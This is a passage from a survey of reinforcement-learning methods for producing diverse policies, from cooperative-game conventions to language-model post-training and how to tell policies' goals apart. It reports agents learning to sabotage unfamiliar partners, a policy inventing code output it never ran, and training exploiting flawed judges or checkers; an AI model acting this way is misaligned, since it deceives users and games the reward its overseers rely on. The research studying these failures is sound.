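In a cooperative game, researchers can use cross-play to search for different conventions as well as to test for them. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, call their method LIPO. It trains a population in which each policy A for the whole team maximises

J(A, A) − λ max over B of J(A, B)

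The first term is A's return in self-play, and the second is its cross-play return with the most compatible other policy B. For example, two people who meet in a corridor might earn 1 if both keep right, 0.8 if both keep left, and 0 if they collide. If the population already has a policy that keeps right, a copy of it scores 1 − λ and a policy that keeps left scores 0.8. The policy that keeps left therefore scores higher if λ is above 0.2. A policy that keeps right and also waves scores no better than a copy.

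Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies can't be similar, but compatible policies can still act differently. LIPO can produce these compatible variations by adding a latent code and a bonus for making the code recognisable, much like SMERL's. The objective also encourages policies to act against partners who behave differently.

In a task where two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks, a set of four LIPO policies covered all four. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, one run produced eight pairs of cooks with six different preferences, such as for chopped onion or for tomato and carrot salad.

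*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that training all the agents at once can be unstable. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead adds one convention at a time. In one test, two players chose left or right several times without seeing each other's choices. Many combinations of choices led to one payoff, but only a single combination led to the other. A method that compared action probabilities typically found several versions of the common solution, while CoMeDi's second convention consistently reached the rare one.

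The researchers then trained an agent on eight Overcooked conventions and tested it with 25 people. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.24 for an agent trained on partners with different action probabilities and 2.08 for one trained by self-play. Minimising cross-play alone gave 2.48, and the rest of the gain came from a correction that discourages sabotage. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, which ordinary self-play had found. Three of the eight conventions almost never matched what people did.

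Minimising cross-play can also favour duplicate policies. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a task where agents meet at one of four corners. A set of four policies that covers all the corners scores 36 − 48α on LIPO's objective, where α is the weight on cross-play. A set with two policies for each of only two corners scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. Objectives that sum pairwise distances can favour duplicates too.

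### What an altered reward leaves behind

A policy that RPG trains on an altered reward may learn only a habit that earned that reward, not a new goal. In Monster-Hunt, the weights [5, 0, 2] reward an agent for meeting the monster with or without its partner. An agent trained on them may learn to pursue the monster in any situation, or it may learn to stay with its partner and approach the monster together. Both agents behave alike when the partner cooperates. With a partner who only eats apples, only the first would keep meeting the monster alone and losing 2 each time.

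Fine-tuning on the original reward could remove either the goal or the habit, but it mainly changes behaviour that affects the return in situations the agents reach. If the pair always meets the monster together, neither agent incurs the penalty for meeting it alone, so a preference for chasing it alone could remain.

In Agar.io, the best altered reward gave agents nothing for eating each other. After fine-tuning restored that reward, they ate each other nearly twice as often but still caught prey together. These counts come from play with the usual partner, so they aren't evidence of what either agent would pursue without that partner.

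In the invented level, the coin is at the right-hand end, so rewarding the agent for reaching the end instead of touching the coin would not change any training return. The switch therefore would not push training toward upper-end instead of upper-coin. To produce both policies deliberately, the designer would also have to move the coin in some training levels.

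## Diversity methods for large pretrained models

The methods so far mostly trained small networks from scratch, so they had to discover each strategy by trial and error. A large language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and it can often solve a problem in several ways. The difficulty is keeping this variety, because reinforcement learning tends to reduce it.

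### How the problem changes

A language model writes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt x plus everything written so far, and each action adds a token. The policy therefore gives a complete answer y the probability

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

For an agent that uses tools, the trajectory also includes its tool calls and their results. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

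Most of the methods below train one policy to give varied answers to the same prompt. Only RePPO trains several policies. If a problem has two good solutions, one policy that uses each approach half the time produces the same mix of answers as two policies that each use one approach. But with two policies, a developer can choose which approach to run and study each one separately.

Training several full copies of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory. The usual solution is a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small set of extra parameters that modifies a shared model whose own parameters stay fixed. *PopuLoRA* (2026) trains a population of adapters and reports that each takes up tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for the shared model.

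Reinforcement learning can reduce variety even when it rewards all correct answers equally. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. It samples A three times as often as B, so a policy gradient step raises A's logit three times as much. The gap widens until, in this simple case, almost all the probability goes to A. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this general pattern *diversity collapse*.

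Other kinds of training after pretraining may also reduce variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories that began with "Once upon a time" and found that models trained to follow instructions wrote much less varied ones than the pretrained models they came from. Asking for several different stories at once did not remove the gap.

### Average success and pass@k

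Researchers often look for this loss with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. It can rise while pass@k falls, as in this example with two problems:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 |
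|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training made the model much better at the first problem but removed its ability to solve the second, so extra attempts hardly help.

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) reports this in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions. Training with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, raised the pretrained policy's success rate on one task from 34 to 73 per cent. But across the BabyAI tasks, the pretrained policy solved more of the grids than the REINFORCE-trained policy when both had many attempts.

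Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, not how many ways it can solve them. A model that always uses the same correct method has a pass@k of 1. Lucky guesses also raise the score when k is large, since a guess that is right 1 per cent of the time gives a pass@160 of 0.80.

### Polychromic objectives

Hamid and colleagues encourage variety by scoring trajectories in sets. For n trajectories from the same state, the *polychromic objective* is

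f(τ₁, …, τₙ) = average return × d(τ₁, …, τₙ)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. In their experiments, d is the share of trajectories that are distinct, or zero if all are alike. With sets of four, the scores work out as follows:

| Set of four answers | Average return | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, one method | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All correct, two methods | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three correct, four methods | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
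| All wrong, four methods | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every trajectory in a set receives the same learning signal, which is the set's score minus the average score of all sampled sets. The wrong answer in the third row therefore gets as much credit as the three correct ones. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because it lets the policy keep exploring an unusual approach before that approach succeeds.

The algorithm adds this objective to PPO. It returns to selected states from earlier episodes, plays eight continuations from each, and groups the continuations into sets of four. It applies the usual PPO update to states it doesn't select. The method therefore needs an environment that can restart from any chosen state.

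The main tests used small networks pretrained on expert demonstrations. Two trajectories counted as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds and 50 combinations of grid and instruction. Four Rooms comes from MiniGrid, a related set of grid worlds.

| Task | Pretrained | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
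| Goto | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 45.4 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

Polychromic PPO also matched or beat the pretrained policy's pass@k at almost every k. Its advantage in the table is small on Synthseq and Four Rooms, where REINFORCE with an added exploration bonus did slightly better. When the agent started in a different room on Goto, Polychromic PPO succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for REINFORCE and 21 per cent for PPO, which did worse than the pretrained policy's 30 per cent.

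*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) extends the objective to language models. Every answer starts from the same prompt, so the algorithm doesn't need to restart partway through. It samples N answers, forms many overlapping sets from them, and gives each answer the average learning signal of the sets that contain it. For example, eight answers give 70 possible sets of four, and each answer belongs to 35 of them. A second language model groups the answers by reasoning strategy to measure diversity. Orney and colleagues report gains in pass@k of up to 20 per cent on mathematics tests.

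One drawback of polychromic objectives is that the best policy may sometimes give wrong answers, because they add variety. Suppose a problem has two correct answers and one wrong one, and a set contains four samples. Splitting evenly between the correct answers gives an expected score of 0.438, but giving the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time raises it to 0.453. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a method that doesn't reward variety for its own sake.

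### Training under reward uncertainty

Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), starts from the idea that varied answers make sense when it is unclear what the user wants. It replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over reward functions R and maximises

E_R [ E [ max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) ) ] ]

ROSA samples n answers, finds the best one under each reward function, and averages those best scores. Like reward-randomized policy gradient in games, it uses several rewards, but it trains one policy on all of them instead of a separate policy on each.

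Suppose half of users want answer A and half want answer B, and the model gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Ordinary training sees an average reward of 0.5 whatever p is, so it has no reason to keep both answers. With two samples, ROSA's objective is

½(1 − (1 − p)²) + ½(1 − p²)

The score is 0.5 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.75 if it gives each of the two answers half the time. Any probability on a third answer that nobody wants lowers the score.

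Under one reward function, an answer's credit is the best score in the whole set minus the best score without that answer. If seven of eight samples are A and one is B, each copy of A gets no credit because the other copies have the same score. The single B gets credit, so training makes B more common.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if m reward functions are equally likely and each accepts a different single answer, the best policy gives each accepted answer with probability 1/m, for any set size of two or more. If the reward functions are not equally likely, the best probabilities depend on the set size. When 80 per cent of users want A and 20 per cent want B, the paper's formula gives an optimal split of 80 to 20 for sets of two answers, but about 55 to 45 for sets of eight.

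The first experiment trained a small transformer from scratch to read three integers and write five more, using two opposed rewards. One reward was +1 if all five had the same parity as the last prompt integer, −1 if all five had the opposite parity, and 0 if they were mixed. The other reward was the negative of the first. The two rewards always average to zero, so ordinary policy gradient learned nothing, and multiplying the reward by a diversity score didn't help. ROSA learned to write same-parity and opposite-parity sequences about equally often. This confirms that the method works as designed, but on a task where ordinary training was bound to fail.

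In a second, more realistic experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Four reward functions each required a correct answer within a different range of lengths: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, and 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall pass@k.

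However, a longer answer is not necessarily a different solution. GX-Chen and colleagues show two answers to the problem of simplifying (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, one of 196 characters and one of 4,245. The longer answer mostly repeats the same two steps and adds general remarks about the uses of complex numbers. Although this is only one example, the longer answer satisfies the "longest" reward without any new mathematics.

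In a third experiment, eight automatic judges scored each answer, but only some of the judges had the correct solution. ROSA worked better with these unreliable rewards than ordinary training or methods that treated the judges' scores pessimistically. Someone must supply ROSA's set of reward functions, which determine what kind of variety it produces.

### RePPO with five adapters

RePPO keeps its policies separate and pushes apart those with similar behavioural descriptors. Hedayatian and colleagues trained five adapters on each of two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, using 5,584 competition mathematics problems. In each of 100 rounds, every adapter wrote eight solutions to each of the same 128 problems.

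The descriptors measured how much of a solution was Python code, how much was lists or headings, how much mathematical notation it used, and how often the policy checked its work. Incorrect solutions received neutral descriptors, so a policy could not become more distinctive by writing wrong answers in an unusual style.

The researchers compared RePPO with five independent PPO runs and with the untrained model prompted with five style instructions. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which of the five policies had written a solution, a task on which chance accuracy is 20 per cent. Pass@40 pools eight answers from each policy.

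| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@40 | Vendi Score | Author identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before training | 0.320 | 0.694 | – | – |
| Qwen3, style instructions | 0.274 | 0.688 | 1.11 | 51% |
| Qwen3, independent PPO | 0.423 | 0.713 | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 0.413 | 0.715 | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, before training | 0.233 | 0.704 | – | – |
| Granite, style instructions | 0.163 | 0.681 | 1.01 | 31% |
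| Granite, independent PPO | 0.560 | 0.793 | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 0.550 | 0.791 | 2.57 | 81% |

RePPO's policies had clearly different styles and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. But together they solved no more problems than the independent runs did, which suggests the new styles brought few new ways of solving problems. Independent PPO also raised pass@40 on both models, so reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce pass@k, at least up to 40 attempts.

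Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that their descriptors mostly produced differences in presentation, and the printed solutions support this. To count the ways to seat six girls and two boys in a row with the boys together, every Qwen3 policy treated the boys as one block and multiplied 7! by 2. To find the area of a triangle, four policies used Heron's formula, while the fifth found the height and used half the base times the height.

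Some of the styles were misleading. One Qwen3 policy included Python code in 92 per cent of its solutions, usually after solving the problem in words. It could not run the code, so it made up the output, which matched what the code would print only half the time.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's trajectory records where it went and what it did, so researchers can compare behavior as well as wording. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses these records in Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO), which, despite its name, trains a single policy. A designer chooses descriptors, such as the types of action or the places visited, and the algorithm samples a group of trajectories for each task.

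TJPO builds on a training method that compares each trajectory with the average of its group, so a bonus shared by the whole group would cancel out. TJPO therefore gives each trajectory its own bonus, based either on that trajectory's average distance from the others or on how much it increases a determinant like the one in DvD.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. The next table shows the effect of λ, the weight on the bonus for visiting different places. The diversity score counts only successful trajectories.

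| Weight λ | Success rate | Location diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.136 |

At λ = 0.3, diversity was 53 per cent higher and success was about one percentage point lower. Penalising repeated words during generation, without retraining the model, barely changed the variety of places it visited.

The most useful evidence comes from tasks with more than one verified solution. TJPO completed the task within users' location restrictions 8.3 percentage points more often than the same method without the bonus. When a change in the environment disrupted the task, its success rate was 7.5 points higher. Neither test involved further training, so the extra variety seems to have had practical value.

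### Distances between texts

Most of the behavioural distances used for small policies work badly on text. The state includes every earlier token, so two answers that begin with different words never reach the same state again, even if they make the same argument. A measure of state overlap would treat them as completely different, and so would the undiscounted trajectory measure.

RSPO's novelty score has a similar problem. A paraphrase with enough unusual synonyms could count as a new strategy, much as hopping along the old route did in the invented level.

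Researchers have tried several ways to compare meaning instead of wording:

- *SetPO* (2026) turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that is meant to represent its meaning. It then calculates a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair.
- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains a classifier to group answers with the same meaning, and multiplies an answer's quality by its diversity.
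- Poly-EPO asks a language model to group answers by strategy, which is closest to what a mathematician would mean by a different solution.

Embeddings, classifiers and judges may all fail to detect a paraphrase. An embedding may place the same proof far apart when it is written in prose and in Python, and place two different proofs close together because they share most of their vocabulary. A classifier or judge can make similar mistakes, and training may exploit them because the model gets a higher reward whenever an old strategy is mislabeled as new. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) rewarded groups of conversing models for messages that differed in meaning from their earlier messages and from each other's. Measured diversity rose, but the reward was not enough to sustain non-degenerate diversity.

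Diversity measured from an agent's actions is harder to inflate by changing its wording. For example, TJPO's location descriptor gives two ALFWorld agents a distance of zero if they visit the same places, even if they explain themselves differently. An agent can still increase this distance by making a pointless detour, so the choice of descriptor matters here too.

### Costs at scale

Kernel matrices are no harder to use with large models, because their size depends on the number of policies or samples. Eight answers give an 8 × 8 matrix whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion. Most of the compute goes to generating the answers and, if a language model acts as judge, processing them. RePPO's five adapters generated 512,000 solutions for each model during training.

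Adapters greatly reduce the memory needed to store a population of policies. Each Qwen3 policy in the RePPO experiment had 34.9 million parameters of its own, about 2 per cent of the shared model. At two bytes per parameter, storing the model and five adapters takes less than 4 gigabytes, compared with 17 for five full copies. A sequential search could also store its earlier policies as adapters, but a method like RSPO would have to calculate the probability of every new answer under each of them. With ten earlier policies, that would take ten extra passes through the model for each answer.

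Ridge Rider would be much harder to scale. The full Hessian of a model with 1.7 billion parameters has about 3 × 10¹⁸ entries, and even the Hessian of one 34.9-million-parameter adapter has 1.2 × 10¹⁵. Hessian-vector products avoid storing the matrix, but the algorithm would need many of them for every branch and would have to estimate each one from sampled answers. A pretrained model is also probably a poor starting point, because pretraining has already fixed many of the choices at which Ridge Rider would branch.

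### Whether the models have different goals

None of the main experiments with polychromic objectives, ROSA, RePPO or TJPO tested whether the trained models pursue different goals. Hamid and colleagues changed the agent's starting point but not its instructions, and TJPO's disruption tests checked whether an agent could still complete its assigned task. ROSA's parity experiment trained one model on two opposed rewards but tested it only on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, so it can't show what the model would do in an unfamiliar situation.

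RePPO's five policies all earned their task reward from an automatic checker that compared the final answer with a reference solution. Each policy might have learned the goal of giving the correct answer or of giving whatever the checker accepts. If the reference solutions are right, both goals earn the same reward in training, and differences in code, notation or headings don't reveal which one a policy has learned.

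## Diversity scores without meaningful differences

A set of policies can have a high diversity score even if every policy solves the task in the same way. *Degenerate diversity* is a high score produced by differences that do not matter to the task. It is common because training favours any difference that raises the score, and a small irrelevant change is often easier to learn than a new strategy.

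### How irrelevant differences raise a score

Some actions have no effect. The football simulator, for example, has duplicate actions that often lead to the same result. When Fu and colleagues trained SIPO with an action-based distance, the policies played almost identically in the scenarios with eleven players per team. They attribute this to the search exploiting the duplicate actions.

Small movements and delays can also make similar behaviour look varied. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at one step. An episode of 1,000 steps allows 1,000 such policies, which all walk the same way but count as different under trajectory divergence. A StarCraft II unit that attacks and then moves looks much like one that moves and then attacks. But at any given step one may be attacking while the other is moving,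 so a measure based on actions can rate them as very different.

Symmetric copies of a strategy can raise the number of strategies counted as well as the diversity score. In the StarCraft battle with two colossi, the two strategies that random restarts found were mirror images of each other.

Policies can also reach different states without affecting the outcome. In Overcooked, for example, two teams can do the same jobs but take different paths across the kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* notes that two such teams can exchange a player and still earn the same reward.

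Optimizing for novelty may even lower a policy's reward. RSPO's determinant score for the Hopper, a one-legged robot, was 0.989 out of 1, but the average return fell from 1,741 for the first policy to 841 for the fifth. The later gaits may be real alternatives, but the score doesn't measure how well they work.

Finally, a search can return to old behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a bonus for differing from its recent policy. It can switch from the upper route to the lower one and earn the bonus again by switching back, without learning a third route. Parker-Holder and colleagues warn that populations can cycle in the same way. RSPO avoids these cycles by comparing each new policy with a fixed set of stored policies.

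### Why every Humanoid score was close to 1

Zhou and colleagues compared RSPO with five other methods on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained five policies with each method and repeated the comparison with three seeds. To score diversity, they adapted DvD's determinant, which has a maximum of 1, for policies that choose actions at random.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D | Humanoid |
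|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 0.033 | 0.418 | 0.188 | 0.965 |
| Diversity-inducing policy gradient | 0.051 | 0.468 | 0.179 | 0.996 |
| Joint training with a cross-entropy bonus | 0.160 | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.999 |
| DvD | 0.275 | 0.656 | 0.542 | 1.000 |
| SMERL | 0.003 | 0.674 | 0.669 | not reported |
| RSPO | 0.359 | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.999 |

On the Humanoid, random restarts of an ordinary policy gradient method already scored 0.965, so the score was of little use for comparing the other methods. RSPO had the highest average on the other three robots. Its lead over DvD on the HalfCheetah is uncertain because DvD's score had a standard deviation of 0.164 across only three runs. The lead on Walker2D is clearer. Zhou and colleagues report that RSPO produced visibly different gaits for each of the HalfCheetah and Hopper, while the other methods often produced very similar gaits despite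 scoring above zero.

The score saturates because the kernel's similarity value falls rapidly towards zero as policies move apart. If every pair among five policies has the same similarity k, then

det(K) = (1 − k)⁴(1 + 4k)

A similarity of 0.69 gives a score of about 0.03, close to the score for random restarts on the HalfCheetah. A similarity of 0.06 gives 0.97, and 0.01 gives 0.999. From there, the score can rise by at most 0.001, however differently the robots walk.

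The Humanoid probably reaches this limit partly because it has 17 motors, while the HalfCheetah has six. The DvD kernel that Zhou and colleagues adapted divides the squared difference between two policies by the number of sampled states, but not by the number of motors. If every pair among five policies differed by about 0.5 on each motor and the length scale were 1, the five would score 0.22 on the HalfCheetah and 0.89 on the Humanoid. The number of motors can't be the whole explanation, because the Hopper has only three and its random restarts scored higher than the HalfCheetah's.

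A wider kernel makes the score more informative. Zhou and colleagues used a kernel with a denominator ten times as large when they tested RSPO's novelty threshold on the Humanoid. With the original kernel, the scores of 0.60 and 0.75 from that test would both round to 1.000. But widening the kernel doesn't help distinguish a new gait from a wiggling finger.

The determinant was even more misleading in the colossi battle. Four policies from random restarts looked identical but scored 0.981. Three other methods all scored 1.000, although Zhou and colleagues counted two distinct strategies from joint training with a cross-entropy bonus, three from DvD and four from RSPO.

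### Agents that fail with strangers on purpose

LIPO and similar methods for cooperative games reward a team for scoring badly with players from other teams. A team can earn this reward by learning to recognise those players and sabotaging games with them, without developing a new convention.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* calls the recognition signal a *handshake*. In an Overcooked example, one player puts a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same team picks it up, but a partner from another team leaves it there, and the first player then ruins the game. The two teams may otherwise cook in the same way.

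Cui and colleagues tested for sabotage in two-player Hanabi. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to build five stacks of cards in order. A perfect score is 25. The players lose a life for each misplayed card, and the game ends with a score of 0 if they lose three.

The researchers used a simpler version of LIPO to train three agents against each of four fixed partners. Each agent played with itself in 75 per cent of games and with its fixed partner in the rest, where the algorithm reversed the sign of the reward. The agents averaged about 23.9 points with themselves and almost none with their fixed partner. Judged by those two scores alone, this would be nearly perfect diversity.

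Cui and colleagues then counted how often an agent played a card that earlier hints had shown to be unplayable. The agents did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times per game with their fixed partner, compared with 0.06 times for an ordinary agent playing with itself. They also did it 1.6 times per game with the other three partners, whom they had not met in training, so they had apparently learned to fail with any unfamiliar partner.

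A low cross-play score does not by itself prove sabotage. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) cites an experiment in which independently trained agents scored 20 to 22 with themselves but 0 to 5 with each other, although nobody had trained them to be incompatible. To identify sabotage, researchers therefore have to look at how a mixed team loses.

### Preventing sabotage

Cui and colleagues' solution, ADVERSITY, prevents an agent from working out who its partner is. The agent acts in a real game, but at each turn the algorithm calculates its reward from an imagined continuation:

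1. The algorithm picks the fixed partner with probability λ, and otherwise picks a copy of the agent.
2. It imagines hidden cards that fit what the agent has seen. If it picked the fixed partner, it assumes that partner's policy produced all the earlier moves. Otherwise it assumes that an earlier version of the agent did.
3. It applies the agent's action to the imagined game, and the chosen partner replies.
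4. It rewards the agent for the points that follow, or reverses the sign if the partner is the fixed one.

The agent sees the same history whether it plays with its own copy or the fixed partner, so it can't sabotage only the fixed partner. It does best by choosing actions that its copy interprets correctly and the fixed partner doesn't. The value of λ starts at 0.25 and falls to zero over a series of seven policies, so the last ones train only to play well.

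The ADVERSITY agents averaged about 24 points with themselves and between 1.9 and 9.1 with their fixed partners. They knowingly played an unplayable card at most 0.1 times per game. One agent, trained to differ from Rank Bot, which prefers hints about a card's rank, learned to use colours to indicate playable cards. It scored 19.8 with Color Bot, which prefers colour hints, while the sabotaging agent trained against Rank Bot scored 1.1 with that bot. This is good evidence that ADVERSITY found a different convention.

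The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Training a single policy involved running 6,400 games in parallel, and Cui and colleagues say the method is hard to scale to many agents. It also requires hidden information, so it wouldn't work in a version of Overcooked where both players see everything.

CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, uses *mixed-play* for such games. Each episode begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches to self-play without warning. After the switch, the agent earns reward for cooperating, so it would often lose reward if it sabotaged the game whenever a handshake failed.

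Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that sabotage remained an open problem after these two methods. They require every policy to be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might use. In their example, one action gives both players −1 whatever the partner does. An agent that wants its partner to lose would always choose this action, and the partner could learn nothing from it. The requirement excludes the action because it is never a best response.

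To enforce this, each agent trains to maximise its own reward with a practice partner called a manipulator, which learns to teach the agent habits that fail with the other agents. This requires extra networks and gradients that pass through the agent's learning steps. The requirement can also be too weak. If some possible partner could hold the score at zero whatever the agent did, every policy would be a best response to that partner.

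### What other remedies cost

Comparing states instead of actions removes differences that have no effect, such as those between duplicate actions. But a footballer who runs in circles far from the ball reaches different states from one who stands still, even if neither affects the attack. Fu and colleagues report that SIPO's Wasserstein distance tolerates random noise in the state, but this is an easier test because the noise, unlike the running, doesn't depend on the policy. The designer still has to choose which features to compare. Fu and colleagues also tried measuring how widely a set of policies spread over the states, but this couldn't distinguish different passing routes in football.

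RSPO's reward-driven bonus requires a separate prediction network for each stored policy, and it does not measure differences that leave the reward unchanged. It can also encourage the agent to incur penalties, because the bonus is the squared error of the network's reward prediction. If the network predicts 0 in an unfamiliar state and the agent incurs a penalty of 2, the bonus is 4 before weighting. Zhou and colleagues turned this bonus off for the four robots, so it did not affect the MuJoCo scores.

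Grouping symmetric policies would reduce the number of strategies found in the colossi battle from two to one for random restarts and from six to five for RSPO. Someone has to identify the symmetries first, and they may be only approximate on a map with uneven ground. Grouping can also remove differences that matter, such as the difference between the red and blue hint conventions in Hanabi.

People who watch recordings, as Zhou and colleagues did, can ignore a wiggling finger without listing it in advance. But they can't watch every episode during training, and comparing every pair in a large finished set takes a long time. They also miss differences not visible in the recordings, such as the one between upper-coin and upper-end.

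Another option is to change the task and see whether some policies do better than others. Zahavy and colleagues ran such tests, and the results suggested that their ten policies trained only on task reward were near-copies of each other. These tests need extra episodes for every policy and every change, and they can reveal only differences that affect performance under the changes tested.

### Deciding which differences matter

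In the invented level, one policy might hop along the upper route while another steps along it. On flat ground, both earn the same reward. If someone added low obstacles that only a hop could clear, the hopping policy would finish and the stepping policy would get stuck. A designer who wants a robust robot should therefore keep both, while one who wants a list of routes should count them as one. Both designers have the same policies and training episodes, so no formula applied to these can determine which count is right.

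Cui and colleagues do not formally define "meaningful diversity" because it depends on the task. They note that different arm movements may be irrelevant to someone looking for new gaits.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* suggests that the differences between two teams are probably irrelevant if exchanging players between them leaves the task reward unchanged. This test is sensible when the purpose is to cooperate with strangers, but it would treat the two routes through the kitchen as the same. A designer who cares about blocked corridors would have to count the routes as different, because if someone blocked one corridor, the team that used it might fail while the other carried on.

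## Different strategies or different goals?

A developer who wants to list what an agent might have learned needs policies with different goals. A policy that pursues the same goal in a different way, such as by taking another path across a kitchen, doesn't help. To tell whether two policies have different goals, the developer needs an account of what a policy's goal is. Researchers use three, based on the policy's behaviour in new situations, on rewards, and on the network's internals.

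### What a policy pursues when the situation changes

The behavioural account is based on what a policy achieves outside training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the *intended objective*, the reward that the designers chose, from the *behavioural objective*, the reward that the agent appears to optimise in a new environment. An agent that is no longer competent in the new environment doesn't appear to optimise anything.

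To distinguish the two cases they use a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which compares two explanations of a trajectory. A *device* follows a rule that links what it sees to what it does, such as turning whenever it faces a wall. An *agent* picks actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | trajectory) = P(trajectory | agent) / ( P(trajectory | agent) + P(trajectory | device) )

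The first probability averages over a list of possible goals and the second over possible rules. Orseau and colleagues tried the test in a grid where the possible goals were four balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
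| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The gap of 6.85 in the third row means that the agent explanation is about 940 times as likely as the other explanation. The slow walk in the fourth row also counts as goal-directed, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule leads to it.

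The same method shows why training episodes can't identify a goal. In the invented level with a coin at its right-hand end, suppose an agent takes the best action for its goal 90 per cent of the time and each of four other actions 2.5 per cent of the time. The best action is the same for "reach the coin" and "reach the end" at every step of training, so a million episodes leave the odds between them unchanged. Now suppose someone moves the coin so that the best actions differ at three steps. If the agent heads for the end at all three, "reach the end" becomes 36³, or 46,656, times as likely as "reach the coin".

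However, someone has to supply the list of goals. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues offer a looser definition, in which behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, and the agent need not represent any of them internally. They also require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform well. So if an agent runs past a coin on a ledge too high for it to reach, this does not show that it prefers the end of the level to the coin.

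### The reward that best explains a policy

A second account defines a policy's goal as the reward function for which that policy would be optimal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers such a reward function from behaviour, but many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of unidentifiability. *Representational unidentifiability* has two causes, and both are harmless. The first is that, in a task without an end, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to every state never changes which policy is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second is that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. *Experimental unidentifiability* is the kind that matters for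 goals, because it occurs when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

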